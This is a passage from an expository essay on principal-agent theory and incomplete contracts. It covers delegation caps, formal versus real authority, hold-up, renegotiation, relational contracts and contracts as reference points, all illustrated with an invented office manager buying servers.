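How much discretion she should give him depends as much on her uncertainty as on his bias. If she knew that the right amount was between $45,000 and $55,000, ordering him to spend $50,000 would never be wrong by more than $5,000, so she would do better to give that order than to let him overspend by $10,000.

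Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is less intuitive, since a veto seems to protect her. Presumably an agent who expects a veto proposes what she will accept, so she learns less from his proposals. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* offers a model with the opposite result. In it, a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop poor proposals he would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are likely enough. Which model fits the office probably depends on the servers quoted. The owner gains little from a veto if they would all do the job, but she might want one if half the salesmen are offering bad servers.

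### When the agent has to find things out

So far we have assumed that the manager knows the right answer from the start. In practice he has to call suppliers and read specifications to find it, and he works harder at this if his findings will affect the decision.

Aghion and Tirole built their model around the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Formal authority can come from a contract or from owning an asset. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows more. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may defer to executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

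In the model, an owner (she) and a manager (he) look into several projects that seem identical until someone investigates them. She learns what they are all worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. Effort costs her g_P(E) and him g_A(e), and these costs rise more and more steeply. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth v to him. (The original uses b for his benefit, but b stands for bias here.) If they carry out his favourite, she gets αB on average, and if they carry out hers, he gets βv on average. The numbers α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how far their interests agree.

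If the owner keeps formal authority, the payoffs are

owner: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

manager: E·β·v + (1 − E)·e·v − g_A(e)

With probability E, the principal knows which project she wants and picks it. Otherwise, if the agent has found anything, she approves whatever he suggests, because on average his favourite is better for her than doing nothing. In that case he has real authority even though she could overrule him.

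The manager raises his effort until the last bit of it costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − E)·v = g_A′(e)

The factor 1 − E is there because his research changes the outcome only when she has done none of her own or has learned nothing from it. If she is likely to know what she wants, she is likely to overrule him, so he has little reason to do more research.

This can make a better-informed owner worse off. Suppose his effort costs e²/2 and v is 0.8, so he chooses e = 0.8(1 − E). Suppose B is 1 and their interests agree closely, with α at 0.9. If she never looks into the projects, he succeeds 80 percent of the time and she gets 0.72 on average. If she informs herself half the time, his success rate falls to 40 percent and she gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.68, even before counting the cost of her own effort. But if α were only 0.5, she would have more reason to distrust his choices, and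 the same change would raise her payoff from 0.4 to 0.6.

She could also give him formal authority. His condition then becomes (1 − βE)·v = g_A′(e), and he works harder because she can suggest her favourite but can't impose it on him. But he then gets his own favourite whenever he knows what it is. An owner who is too busy to step in often, or is known for stepping in only on important matters, keeps her right to decide but leaves her manager more real authority, which also encourages him to work harder.

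Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer watching improves behaviour. The owner can check whether the manager took a free trip from a supplier without discouraging him, but he will do less research if he expects her to replace his choice of server with her own.

The prospect of being overruled also affects what the manager tells the owner. In one extension of the model, he has information that would make her own investigation easier. When she has formal authority, he gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, that is, if he expects more from her informed choice than from the chance to get his own way. If their interests differ a lot, he keeps quiet. When he has formal authority, he always gains from her knowing more, since she can only make suggestions. An owner who reserves every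 decision may therefore learn less from her manager.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between the two, called contingent delegation. The agent can go ahead without approval, and the principal can stop the project later at some cost, so she steps in only when the loss is bigger than the cost of reversing the project. This suits a server subscription that she can cancel next month, but it works much less well for a purchase, because her right to review the decision is worth almost nothing if the supplier won't take the machines back.

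Their model favours delegating decisions that matter little to the principal and a lot to the agent. They observe that firms very often leave purchasing and manufacturing to their divisions but traditionally centralise advertising, union bargaining and long-term investment, where one division's choice could hurt the others. They present this as consistent with the theory but say only more thorough studies could settle it.

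### What the owner needs to know

To set the best cap, the owner has to know the manager's bias, but a moderate error still leaves her better off than a fixed order would. If she thinks the bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at $90,000 when the bias is really 0.3, her loss is about 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right cap and 0.083 under a fixed order. If she makes the opposite mistake and caps a manager with a bias of 0.1 at $70,000, she loses about 0.015 instead of 0.0087.

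A spending cap doesn't help if the principal is wrong about the direction of the manager's bias. If he is proud of saving money and always spends too little, she needs to set a minimum instead, and she might not find this out until the cheap machines he bought begin to fail.

The bias may also vary with the circumstances. Ball and Gao report a 1991 result by Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano that the principal should allow just two choices if the bias changes sharply enough with the circumstances. Alonso and Matouschek find that a simple interval is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. A spending cap is therefore a sensible default for a fairly trustworthy manager, but it doesn't suit every kind of conflict.

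The rule that less bias is better also assumes an agent who is already informed. Ball and Gao study an agent who must do costly research to learn the state, and may fail. Without research, a manager with a bias of 0.1 would choose $60,000. If the bias is small, the owner should cap his spending and also forbid a band of amounts around $60,000, so that he has more reason to do the research. With an unbiased manager, the forbidden band would sit around $50,000, which is also the owner's own best guess, so she would lose more by giving him the same incentive. For some research costs, she therefore prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one. Few owners, though, could measure a manager's bias and research costs well enough to use this result.

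The assumption that the owner sticks to her limits is harder to defend. If the manager spends $70,000 under a $90,000 cap, she can work out that the right amount was $60,000, and she will be tempted to trim the order. If she does it once, next time he will ask for $80,000. They are then back to cheap talk, with a loss of about 0.03 instead of 0.0087. The law doesn't help her commit, because the continuing control that DeMott describes lets her change her instructions at any time. This protects her from a bad choice but makes her promise not to interfere less believable.

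Repeated dealings can partly replace a binding promise. An owner who plans to employ managers for the next twenty years has a reason not to overrule the current manager's order. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) models a principal who deals with a long series of short-term agents. When the bias is small, the best arrangement is again to let the agent decide up to a threshold, for almost any distribution of the state.

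### Choices that nobody listed

The delegation model also assumes that the owner knows which choices exist. She may not know whether the right figure is $30,000 or $80,000, but she knows that the manager will choose an amount to spend. The model leaves out other kinds of choices, such as a supplier's offer to take the old machines away and rent the firm capacity for five years with nothing to pay up front. That offer would satisfy a $90,000 cap on this month's spending but might still be a terrible deal.

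A list of permitted purchases would exclude the offer, along with any good purchase the owner hadn't foreseen, while a list of forbidden purchases would allow the offer. The owner can't use the model to choose between the two kinds of list here, because calculating the cap requires a loss for every possible choice, and she can't assign a loss to a choice she hasn't thought of.

Aghion and Tirole get closer to the problem by assuming that nobody can describe the projects in advance. But the owner in their model still knows what her favourite project will be worth once someone finds it, and how much of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. In the main version, she also knows that the agent's favourite will never leave her worse off than doing nothing, so she can safely approve it without looking. If one of the possible projects would harm her, she should withhold approval until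 the agent has shown that his proposal isn't that one.

They also consider a project that the agent would enjoy without doing any research and that would hurt the principal. If both sides know about it beforehand, the contract can rule it out. If they discover what it does only later, the principal needs a veto that applies then. If the action is unforeseen, she has only the veto, which works only if she hears about the action before it happens. So she depends on the agent to notice that the action is outside the familiar range of choices and to tell her.

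This gives the manager a reason to ask the owner, and the cheap-talk numbers don't weaken it. In those models he knows exactly what she wants, which is to spend θ, so he has nothing to ask her. The only open question is how much of what he knows will reach her. With the rental offer, she knows things that he doesn't, such as whether she plans to sell the firm next year. Even if his advice would tell her little, he could learn this by asking.

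A rough calculation shows when asking is worth it. Suppose there is a probability p that she would welcome the rental, in which case it gains her G, and otherwise it costs her H. Asking takes k of her time, and she can tell which case applies once she hears about it. On average,

- if he signs without asking, she gets pG − (1 − p)H
- if he asks, she gets pG − k
- if he ignores the offer, she gets nothing

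Asking is best when k is smaller than both (1 − p)H and pG. For example, if p is 0.7, G is $5,000, H is $20,000 and k is $100 (again, invented figures), signing without asking loses her $2,500 on average, while asking gains her $3,400. He should therefore ask, even though she would probably welcome the deal.

But the manager has to estimate p and H himself, and he likes new equipment. If he puts p at 0.99, the expected harm drops to $200. At 0.996 it is $80, and he can tell himself that the question isn't worth her time.

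## 1986–1999: Control and renegotiation when the contract is silent

In most of the delegation models, the owner's difficulty is that her manager knows more than she does. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart removed that difference. In their model, both sides see everything and can bargain freely once something unexpected happens, so they always deal with it sensibly. They can still lose money, because each made earlier decisions based partly on who would have the stronger bargaining position.

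Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover whatever it leaves undecided. Residual control rights belong to the owner of the asset concerned. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

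On this view, the office manager has no residual control over the new servers, because they belong to the firm. If something comes up that nobody mentioned, the owner decides, and the manager has only as much say as she has given him. His job title makes no difference. Grossman and Hart treat employees and outside contractors alike if the firm supplies all the tools. They care more about whether, say, an insurance agent owns his client list. The manager still controls his own time and skill, though.

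### The hold-up problem

Suppose the new servers stand idle at night. The manager could write software that lets them do overnight jobs for outside customers, who would pay $50,000. Writing it would take up his weekends for a year and cost him $30,000 in freelance work. The software would run only on these machines, and nobody has ever discussed what they should do at night. (These figures, and the others about the office and its suppliers below, are invented.)

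Once he has written the software, he needs the owner's permission to run it. The software is worthless without her servers, and her servers earn nothing at night without the software, so suppose they split the $50,000 equally. He gets $25,000 for work that cost him $30,000. He expects this, so he doesn't write the software, and they miss a joint gain of $20,000.

Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it can arise even if the owner isn't greedy. An equal split of $50,000 looks fair when they negotiate, but by then the other party has already spent the $30,000 and can't recover it by walking away.

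If the manager owned the servers and rented daytime capacity to the firm, he would have residual control over their use at night. He would keep the whole $50,000 and write the software.

Grossman and Hart assume that the owner can't promise him $40,000 in advance, because the later decisions are too complex to describe beforehand and a court couldn't check how much effort he had put in. That is hard to believe in this example, where a short email could probably describe the agreement, but easier to believe if nobody yet knows what idle servers might be good for.

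In the best-known historical example, Fisher Body supplied General Motors with car bodies under an exclusive contract. On the usual account, Fisher Body used an unexpected surge in demand in the 1920s to raise its prices, and General Motors bought the company in 1926 to stop this. Ronald Coase challenged that history in 2000, so it is safer to use the case as an illustration than as evidence.

### How the old terms shape the new ones

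When two sides renegotiate, the original contract still matters because it determines what each gets if the talks fail. Grossman and Hart assume that each side receives its fallback plus half of whatever they gain by agreeing:

investor's share = d₁ + ½(V − d₁ − d₂)

Here V is the total value if they agree, d₁ is the investor's fallback, and d₂ is the other side's. The manager writes the software only if his share is at least $30,000.

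| What the original terms say about the nights | His fallback | Her fallback | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and she owns the servers | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Nothing, and she could rent them to someone else | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| He may use them at weekends, which would earn him $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| He owns the servers | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The weekend clause is enough to make him write the software, even though he never has to rely on it. The two of them will agree to run the machines every night, because that earns more, and the clause only affects how they divide the money.

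A fallback helps only if it rewards the investment. Suppose the owner guaranteed him $20,000 whether or not he wrote the software. He would get $45,000 after writing it, which is $15,000 after subtracting his costs, but $20,000 if he did nothing.

Grossman and Hart prove the general version with investments that can be any size. If Bᵢ is manager i's benefit, net of costs, and aᵢ is his investment, he chooses aᵢ so that

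½ × ∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ (at the fallback) + ½ × ∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ (at the agreed outcome) = 0

The efficient investment would put all the weight on the agreed outcome. He puts half of it on a breakdown that never happens.

### Who should have control

Giving the manager the servers solves his problem but may create one for the owner. If she also had to spend $30,000 to make the night work possible, for instance on cooling equipment that is useless elsewhere, she would now need his permission to benefit from it. Grossman and Hart conclude that if a decision hardly affects one side, the other side should control it. If the decision matters to both sides, every arrangement distorts someone's investment, and the two sides should choose the one that does the least damage.

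In Hart's example of the power plant and the mine, the side with control can make the other adapt. A power company that owns the mine can order coal from a part of it with less ash, while a mining company that owns the plant can have the boiler altered to burn the ashy coal.

The owner can't avoid the problem by promising to use her control only when it helps. Residual rights are by definition the powers nobody could specify in advance, so she can't write down when she will hold back.

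In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduce control to a single power, the right to exclude people from an asset. They describe a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one possible customer, a tycoon. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing elsewhere. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He would get a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with him, because the skipper is easily replaced. The chef then gets half, or 120, so he learns the cuisine.

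The chef would also get 120 if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can add another 240 of value, also at a cost of 100, by learning the history of the islands. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would face the same three-way split. Only the tycoon's ownership makes both the chef and the skipper invest. The tycoon should own the yacht, although he invests nothing himself, because neither of them can earn anything without him.

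This gives an agent a reason to serve his principal that doesn't depend on a legal duty of loyalty. People who need an asset to be productive will partly act in the interest of whoever can deny them access to it. The manager learns what the owner likes because she decides whether he keeps his access next year. If a hosting company employed him, rented him out and controlled his access instead, he would have more reason to please that company.

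### Asking for new terms

The manager can't reach the $50,000 outcome by deciding that "replace the office servers" covers running them at night for his own customers. That would be a poor reinterpretation of the instruction. In a renegotiation, by contrast, he can propose any terms he likes, but the old ones stand until the owner agrees.

But the manager has to agree too, so he can ask for payment. Suppose the insurer's deadline is two days away, nobody said whose job it was to move the old files, and only the manager knows how. Missing the deadline would cost the owner $20,000. If they split that saving equally, he gets $10,000 for an afternoon's work. She wants him to do it and it pays him well, but we can't tell from either fact whether he is entitled to charge.

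The law gives an agent less room for this than a trading partner has. If moving the files falls within his job, he must follow her lawful instruction to do it, and his main threat is to resign. A printer with no duty of loyalty to the publisher can simply name a price for the second print run. (AI researchers later asked whether changing an AI system's goal would mean "buying out" the old one.)

This complicates the advice that an agent should ask when in doubt. Asking is little trouble for the principal if she only has to answer. But if the agent can charge for his consent, he gains from gaps that only he can fill, and he might keep the passwords to himself to preserve such a gap. A principal who has dealt with a few agents like that may prefer one who goes ahead and tells her afterwards.

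### When both sides know the terms will change

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, consider parties who can't describe future events well enough for a court to tell which one has occurred. The parties can partly make up for this by agreeing on a procedure for revising the terms later. But they can also replace the contract whenever they both prefer a new one, which limits what any such procedure can achieve.

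Being free to renegotiate can hurt the parties. Kultti (2005), in *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2*, explains that they can anticipate the result of any renegotiation, so if they could rule renegotiation out, they could write that same result into the original contract. They would therefore lose nothing by ruling it out, and they could commit to threats that they would otherwise abandon. His example is a banking crisis in which some of those involved knew that they would be rescued.

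Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 how renegotiation can undermine pay for performance. Suppose the owner promises the manager a $10,000 bonus if the new servers run for a year without failing. Installing them carefully is $3,000 worth of trouble to him and raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent, so the bonus gives him a good reason to be careful.

Once the servers are in, however, the bonus can no longer affect how carefully he works. Now it only exposes him to bad luck. If he was careful, it is worth $9,000 on average, but because he dislikes risk, he might accept a certain $8,500 instead. She would save $500 on average, so both would prefer the swap. But if he expects that offer, and she can't see how carefully he worked, he may as well be careless and take the $8,500. She knows this too, so she won't make the offer to a manager she expects to have been careless.

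Fudenberg and Tirole found that no contract can then ensure that the agent works hard. He works hard some of the time, and the principal offers him a choice between a safe payment, which he takes if he slacked, and a riskier one tied to the result, which he takes if he worked. The principal would do better if she could refuse to discuss the bonus until the year was over.

### Contracts designed to prevent hold-up

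Other economists looked for contracts that protect an investment even when the parties may renegotiate. In 1995, Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt proposed one of the simplest, an option that lets the seller decide whether to deliver at a price fixed in advance.

Suppose a supplier can build the firm a storage system for $80,000, and the owner values it at $100,000. If the supplier spends $30,000 on tools that fit only this job, it can cut its building cost to $30,000. Without a contract, they would later split the gain evenly. That gain would be $20,000 without the tools and $70,000 with them, so the supplier's half would rise by $25,000, which is less than the tools cost. If they fix the price at $90,000 today, the supplier keeps the full $50,000 it saves, so it buys the tools.

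The option works only if a court can tell whether the supplier delivered. Moore and Hart had assumed that a court could see only whether the trade took place, not who had prevented it. Under that assumption, an owner who no longer wanted the system could refuse it and blame the supplier, and the two would bargain again. Courts can often check a delivery, so the later assumption seems better for servers. In a 2011 laboratory experiment, Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz found that option contracts may reduce hold-up even when people can renegotiate.

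Whether a fixed-price contract encourages investment also depends on who benefits from it. Suppose the tools don't change the supplier's costs but raise the system's value to the owner from $100,000 to $150,000. At a fixed price of $90,000, the supplier earns $10,000 with or without the tools, so it won't buy them. Without a contract, it would get half of the extra value, or $25,000, so it would buy the tools if they cost $20,000.

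Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch showed in 1999 that when investments benefit the other side in this way and the parties can't rule out renegotiation, they may do best with no contract. This matters for agents because much of a good agent's investment is of this kind. When the manager spends a week learning how the firm uses its files, nearly all the benefit goes to the owner.

### When another term makes the result worse

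An owner who dislikes how her manager fills gaps in the contract can make things worse by adding more terms, if the job has several parts and she can measure only some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991. In their best-known example, teachers who are paid for test scores will spend less time on things that tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

The manager might spend 40 hours on the servers. His first 20 hours of comparing prices save the firm $6,000, and another 20 would save only $1,000 more. If he spends those last 20 hours checking that the machines suit the firm's software, he prevents $8,000 worth of faults, but nobody can measure faults that didn't happen. On a fixed salary he has no reason to favour either task, so he splits his time as the owner would wish and produces $14,000 of value. If she adds a bonus of 10 percent of the price savings,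 he earns $600 by splitting his time or $700 by spending all of it on prices, so he stops checking. The value she keeps after paying the bonus falls to $6,300.

The argument relies on the manager doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If he would otherwise do no work in the 40 hours, she would rather have the $6,300. Holmström and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why home-building contracts seldom reward finishing on time. The completion date is easy to check, but a builder rushing to meet it can hide bad work behind the plaster.

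Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston made a different case for vagueness in 1998, which they called strategic ambiguity. If part of a deal can't go in an enforceable contract, the parties may want to leave out other parts that could. Suppose the firm will need a year of maintenance after the servers arrive, which would earn the supplier $5,000. Careful installation costs the supplier an extra $2,000, and the owner could see whether the work was careful but couldn't prove it in court. If she guarantees the maintenance work in the contract, the supplier gets its $5,000 however badly it installs the machines. The supplier has a reason to be careful if she leaves maintenance out and decides who gets that work after seeing the installation.

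Her silence works only because she would want to hire a careful supplier again and avoid a careless one. If every other maintenance firm had a six-month waiting list, the supplier would know that it would get the job however careful it was. The supplier also has to understand that her silence leaves her free to choose. A supplier that assumed maintenance came with the sale would have mistaken a deliberate gap for an oversight.

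Detailed contracts can also create loopholes. *Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) models a seller who can invest in an improved version of a product. The two sides may not describe the improvement accurately, and the seller may be able to devise a different product that fits the same wording. A buyer who spells out what she wants therefore risks getting something that only meets the description. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Organizations and Markets, 2013) describes a further argument, by Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, that explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder. The argument depends on people feeling aggrieved when they think they have done badly.

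Specific terms, such as a deadline or a spending cap, still help when the owner cares mostly about what they measure. They do harm when the manager can meet them by neglecting something the owner can't measure, or when they remove a choice the owner was using to reward good work.

### Do unforeseen events matter at all?

All of these models restrict what the parties can write down. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) asked whether rational parties would face this restriction. The parties in the models can't describe what may happen, but they can calculate what it would be worth to them, since otherwise they couldn't decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole argued that knowing these payoffs is usually enough to overcome the restriction.

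They propose writing the contract in terms of payoffs and filling in the physical details later. The owner and the manager can't name an arrangement that nobody has invented, but they can agree today to adopt one that is worth $10,000 to her and $2,000 to him if it turns up. When it does, someone has to say what it is and what it is worth, and the contract has to give that person a reason to tell the truth.

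In the version with large fines, one side announces which actions are now possible and what each is worth to both of them. The other side can accept or challenge the announcement. If it accepts, the contract determines the action. Suppose the manager claims that a new arrangement is worth $8,000 to him. The owner can test this by offering him a choice between the arrangement and $7,900 in cash. If his claim is true, he picks the arrangement. If the arrangement is really worth only $5,000 to him, he takes the cash, which exposes the lie, and he pays a heavy fine. The owner also pays a fine if her challenge fails, which discourages her from challenging without good reason.

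Maskin and Tirole add an opening round so that the two sides would hardly ever need the full procedure. One side proposes a single action, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the procedure. Because both know how the procedure would end, the first side proposes the right action. To an outsider, this would look much like an ordinary office where the manager suggests something and the owner agrees.

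One of the theorem's exceptions concerns agents directly. Suppose a worker who tries hard always produces blue widgets and one who slacks produces red ones, and nobody cares about the colour. If the buyer could foresee this, she would pay only for blue. Otherwise, she can't use the colour later, because the procedure can reveal only facts that affect what the two of them want. She then has to pay according to quality, which depends partly on luck. A log of how many suppliers the manager called is similar to the widget's colour. It doesn't change what the servers are worth, but an owner who had thought to ask for it in advance would find it very useful.

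Maskin and Tirole say the theorem applies to virtually all the incomplete-contract models they know of, because those models fall outside these exceptions. They criticise the models' foundations but don't deny that drafting costs matter in practice. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (2002), Maskin calls the literature's insights into ownership valuable. Tirole thinks complete-contract models might be able to explain ownership and authority too.

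### Renegotiation and complexity

Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal developed a closely related argument the same year. Both arguments rely on renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole's procedure keeps people honest by threatening them with bad outcomes, such as cancelling the project and paying an outsider. But two people facing such an outcome would both rather renegotiate the contract and share what they could save.

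Tirole's contract for an invention that nobody can describe beforehand has the same weakness. Suppose the invention is worth 100 to the firm and the agreed price is also 100. If the firm and the researcher can renegotiate, the firm can reject the invention, which leaves them with no contract and 100 to share. If they split it equally, the firm pays 50 instead of 100, so it will always reject the invention first.

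Complexity also makes contracts less useful. Segal considers a buyer and a seller who may eventually want to trade any of a large number of goods, only one of which will turn out to be right. A contract that names a good today almost certainly names the wrong one, so they will have to renegotiate it. He shows that as the number of possible goods grows, even the best contract does hardly better than having none. As they would without a contract, the parties split the gains afterwards, and it again matters who owns what.

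Each side needs an assumption that the other rejects. Maskin and Tirole need parties who can assign probabilities to their future payoffs and bind themselves not to renegotiate. They suggest that rational parties could find a way to bind themselves, since they would gain by it. They also show that renegotiation does no harm in the usual models if the parties are even slightly averse to risk, presumably because a contract can then threaten both with a gamble they can't undo once it is settled. Hart, Moore and Segal need parties who can't bind themselves and don't mind risk, and a future too complicated to narrow down.

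For an owner and her manager, the assumption that parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate seems the less realistic of the two. They talk every day, and it is hard to imagine who would stop them from agreeing to a change. But Hart and Moore's parties are also implausible, because they can calculate exactly what a surprise will be worth without being able to say anything else about it. An owner who gets an unusual offer to rent capacity for five years has trouble both valuing it and describing it.

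Later work found another problem with the challenge procedures, unrelated to renegotiation. Suppose a supplier has built a system that is worth either 100 or 60 to the owner, and she is supposed to pay what it is worth. If she says 60, the supplier can challenge her. She then pays a fine of 50 and may buy the system for 80. If it is worth 100, she will buy it, which proves that she lied, and the supplier collects the fine. If it is worth 60, she will decline, and the supplier pays a fine too. She therefore tells the truth as long as both are certain of the value and each knows that the other is.

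Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed in 2012 that honesty can break down if the supplier and owner each have even a tiny chance of misjudging the value. The supplier might think the system is worth 100 when the owner says 60. If he expects her to be honest, he has to conclude that one of them has made a mistake and that she really believes it is worth 60. He can't count on her buying at 80, so he doesn't risk the fine. She can therefore safely say 60 when she knows it is worth 100. Two people in an office will often disagree far more than this about what a system is worth, so they would probably do better to settle in advance who decides.

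## 2003–2024: Unwritten terms and the spirit of an agreement

Even when the parties have settled who decides, courts can't enforce much of what they expect from each other. The owner can order the manager to install the servers, but she can't sue him for doing it grudgingly, and he can't sue her over a bonus she promised for "good work". People make promises like these all the time and mostly keep them. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed businesspeople and lawyers in Wisconsin for a 1963 study and found that firms often planned their deals loosely. They usually settled disputes without mentioning the contract or threatening to sue, largely because they wanted to do business again.

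Economists call an agreement that holds for this reason a relational contract. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with the parties' own reasons for keeping their word.

### When a promise is worth keeping

In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) worked out how far people can rely on unwritten promises. People keep such a promise only if the future value of the relationship at least equals what they would gain by breaking it.

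Suppose the owner promises the manager a $5,000 bonus for every year in which he looks after the servers well. (The office figures in this section are invented.) Even after she pays the bonus, having a manager who trusts her is worth $2,000 a year more to her than having one who doesn't. When the bonus falls due, she can keep the $5,000, but she then loses $2,000 every year from next year on. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar next year is worth to her today, allowing for the chance that one of them will have left by then. She pays if

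δ/(1 − δ) × $2,000 ≥ $5,000

With δ at 0.8, the left side is $8,000, so she pays, but at 0.7 the left side falls to about $4,670 and she doesn't. If the manager announces that he will retire next spring, he puts his last bonus at risk, even if his work has been good.

The condition applies to their combined gain from the relationship, because they can shift gains between them by adjusting his salary. If each gained $1,000 a year, her share would support a bonus of only $4,000 at a δ of 0.8. Cutting his salary by $500 a year would raise that limit to $6,000, and he would still be better off staying.

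A bonus is harder to sustain when only the owner can judge the work, since she can save $5,000 by claiming to be disappointed. Levin found that the best arrangement then ends the relationship after poor performance. This seems wasteful, but it means the owner also loses a good manager if she complains falsely.

All this assumes that both sides know what they promised. If the manager waits two months for prices to fall, he may think he has looked after her interests while she thinks he has let her down. A valuable relationship gives them a reason to resolve the disagreement but doesn't determine who is right.

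### Discretion on loan

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy applied the same reasoning to authority in 1999. They argued that a firm can't formally give a subordinate the right to decide, because his boss can always overturn his decision. She can only lend him that right by promising not to interfere, and she can take it back whenever she likes.

Suppose the manager picks machines that cost $3,000 more than the ones the owner would have chosen, and the owner sees no benefit in them. If she overrules him, he will stop putting effort into finding good suppliers. With δ at 0.8, she leaves his choice alone if that effort is worth at least $750 a year to her, because 4 × $750 = $3,000.

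They also found that the boss is more tempted to break her promise when she can see exactly what she loses from each of her subordinate's choices, because she will keep noticing ones she would like to reverse.

An agent can reasonably rely on informally delegated authority, up to a point. If the owner has let the manager choose suppliers for five years, her conduct probably gives him actual authority to do so again. But an owner who tolerates a $3,000 disagreement for the sake of the relationship won't tolerate a $30,000 one. The manager should be careful about treating her tolerance of small departures as permission for a large one, especially since she has probably never thought about where the limit is.

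### The letter and the spirit

In the hold-up models, the parties bargain sensibly after a surprise. Hart and Moore (2008) dropped that assumption in *Contracts as Reference Points*. They distinguish perfunctory performance, which keeps to the letter of a contract, from consummate performance, which keeps to its spirit. Courts can enforce only perfunctory performance. In their example of a wedding, a judge can tell whether the caterer provided food, but not whether the cake was good or the host was friendly to the staff.

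Hart and Moore assume that keeping to the spirit of a contract is little or no burden, so people do it willingly as long as they feel they are getting what they are entitled to. People judge what they are entitled to by the contract. Nobody feels entitled to more than the best outcome it allows, but if it allows several, each side feels entitled to its own favourite. A disappointed party then keeps to the spirit less fully, which Hart and Moore call shading. For example, a caterer might skimp on ingredients or refuse to talk through last-minute worries, and a host might quibble or pay late.

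Their simplest case has a buyer who values a product at 100 and a seller who can make it for nothing. They have agreed no price and can no longer easily find anyone else to trade with. Any price from 0 to 100 is possible, so the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller feels entitled to 100. If they settle on a price p, the buyer is aggrieved by p and the seller by 100 − p. Each one shades until the other has lost a fraction θ of that grievance:

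buyer's payoff = (100 − p) − θ(100 − p) = (1 − θ)(100 − p)

seller's payoff = p − θp = (1 − θ)p

Together they get 100(1 − θ), so they lose 100θ whatever the price. If θ is 0.2 and the price is 50, each ends up with 40 instead of 50. The buyer can't reduce the loss by offering more, because the seller's grievance shrinks by exactly as much as the buyer's grows. They can't sign a contract not to shade either, because no court could tell whether they had.

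The buyer and seller could have avoided the whole loss by fixing a price at the start, when the buyer had many sellers to choose from, because neither would then have had anything to resent. Hart and Moore think competition matters because it shows both sides that nobody else was getting better terms.

But feeling entitled to something doesn't make a party entitled to it, since both sides can feel entitled to the whole 100 and they can't both be right. An agent also has less freedom to shade than a caterer. If the manager is annoyed with the owner and deliberately reads her instructions in the least helpful way, he acts without authority, though she would find that very hard to prove.

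### What to fix and what to leave open

If vagueness only caused grievances, people would fix everything in advance. But a fixed price can prevent a worthwhile trade. Hart and Moore give an example with three possible situations:

| | Worth to buyer | Cost to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 9 | 0 |
| Both high | 20 | 10 |
| High value, low cost | 20 | 0 |

At a fixed price of 9, the seller refuses to trade when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both high. At a fixed price of 10, the buyer refuses when both are low. If the contract lets the buyer choose any price from 9 to 10, they always trade, but in the third situation, where value is high and cost is low, they can argue over where in that range the price should fall, and they lose θ. If the three situations are equally likely and θ is 0.2, the range yields 12.9 on average, compared with 10 for the better of the two fixed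 prices. The fixed price of 10 does better than the range only if the low-value situation is very unlikely.

Another example in the paper is a musician hired for an evening, who could play Bach or Shostakovich. The host will find out later which he prefers. Suppose his preferred composer is worth 30 more to him but costs the musician 10 more in effort. If they fix the composer in advance, they will be wrong half the time and lose an average of ½ × (30 − 10) = 10. If the host chooses on the night, the musician resents the extra effort, and with θ at 0.2 they lose only 0.2 × 10 = 2. So they should fix the fee and let the host choose the music. If the choice mattered much more to the musician, they should leave it to her.

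This supports Simon's account of employment, in which the wage is fixed and the task is left open, and explains why the wage in particular should be fixed. Any change in the wage is a gain for one side and an equal loss for the other, so leaving it open invites a quarrel and achieves nothing. Leaving the task open at least lets the two sides pick a better one. By the same reasoning, the owner should settle the manager's bonus before the servers arrive but can safely let the manager decide which room to start in.

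Hart and Moore admit that their assumptions are strong. For example, the musician might happily accept Bach because she had agreed that the host could choose. They also note that people compare themselves with outsiders, as when an employee finds out that a less skilled newcomer earns more. When outside prices are likely to move a lot but will be clear by the time of the trade, the parties may do better to wait before agreeing on anything. A family might reasonably fix a caterer's price six months before a wedding, but not five years before.

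### The experiment

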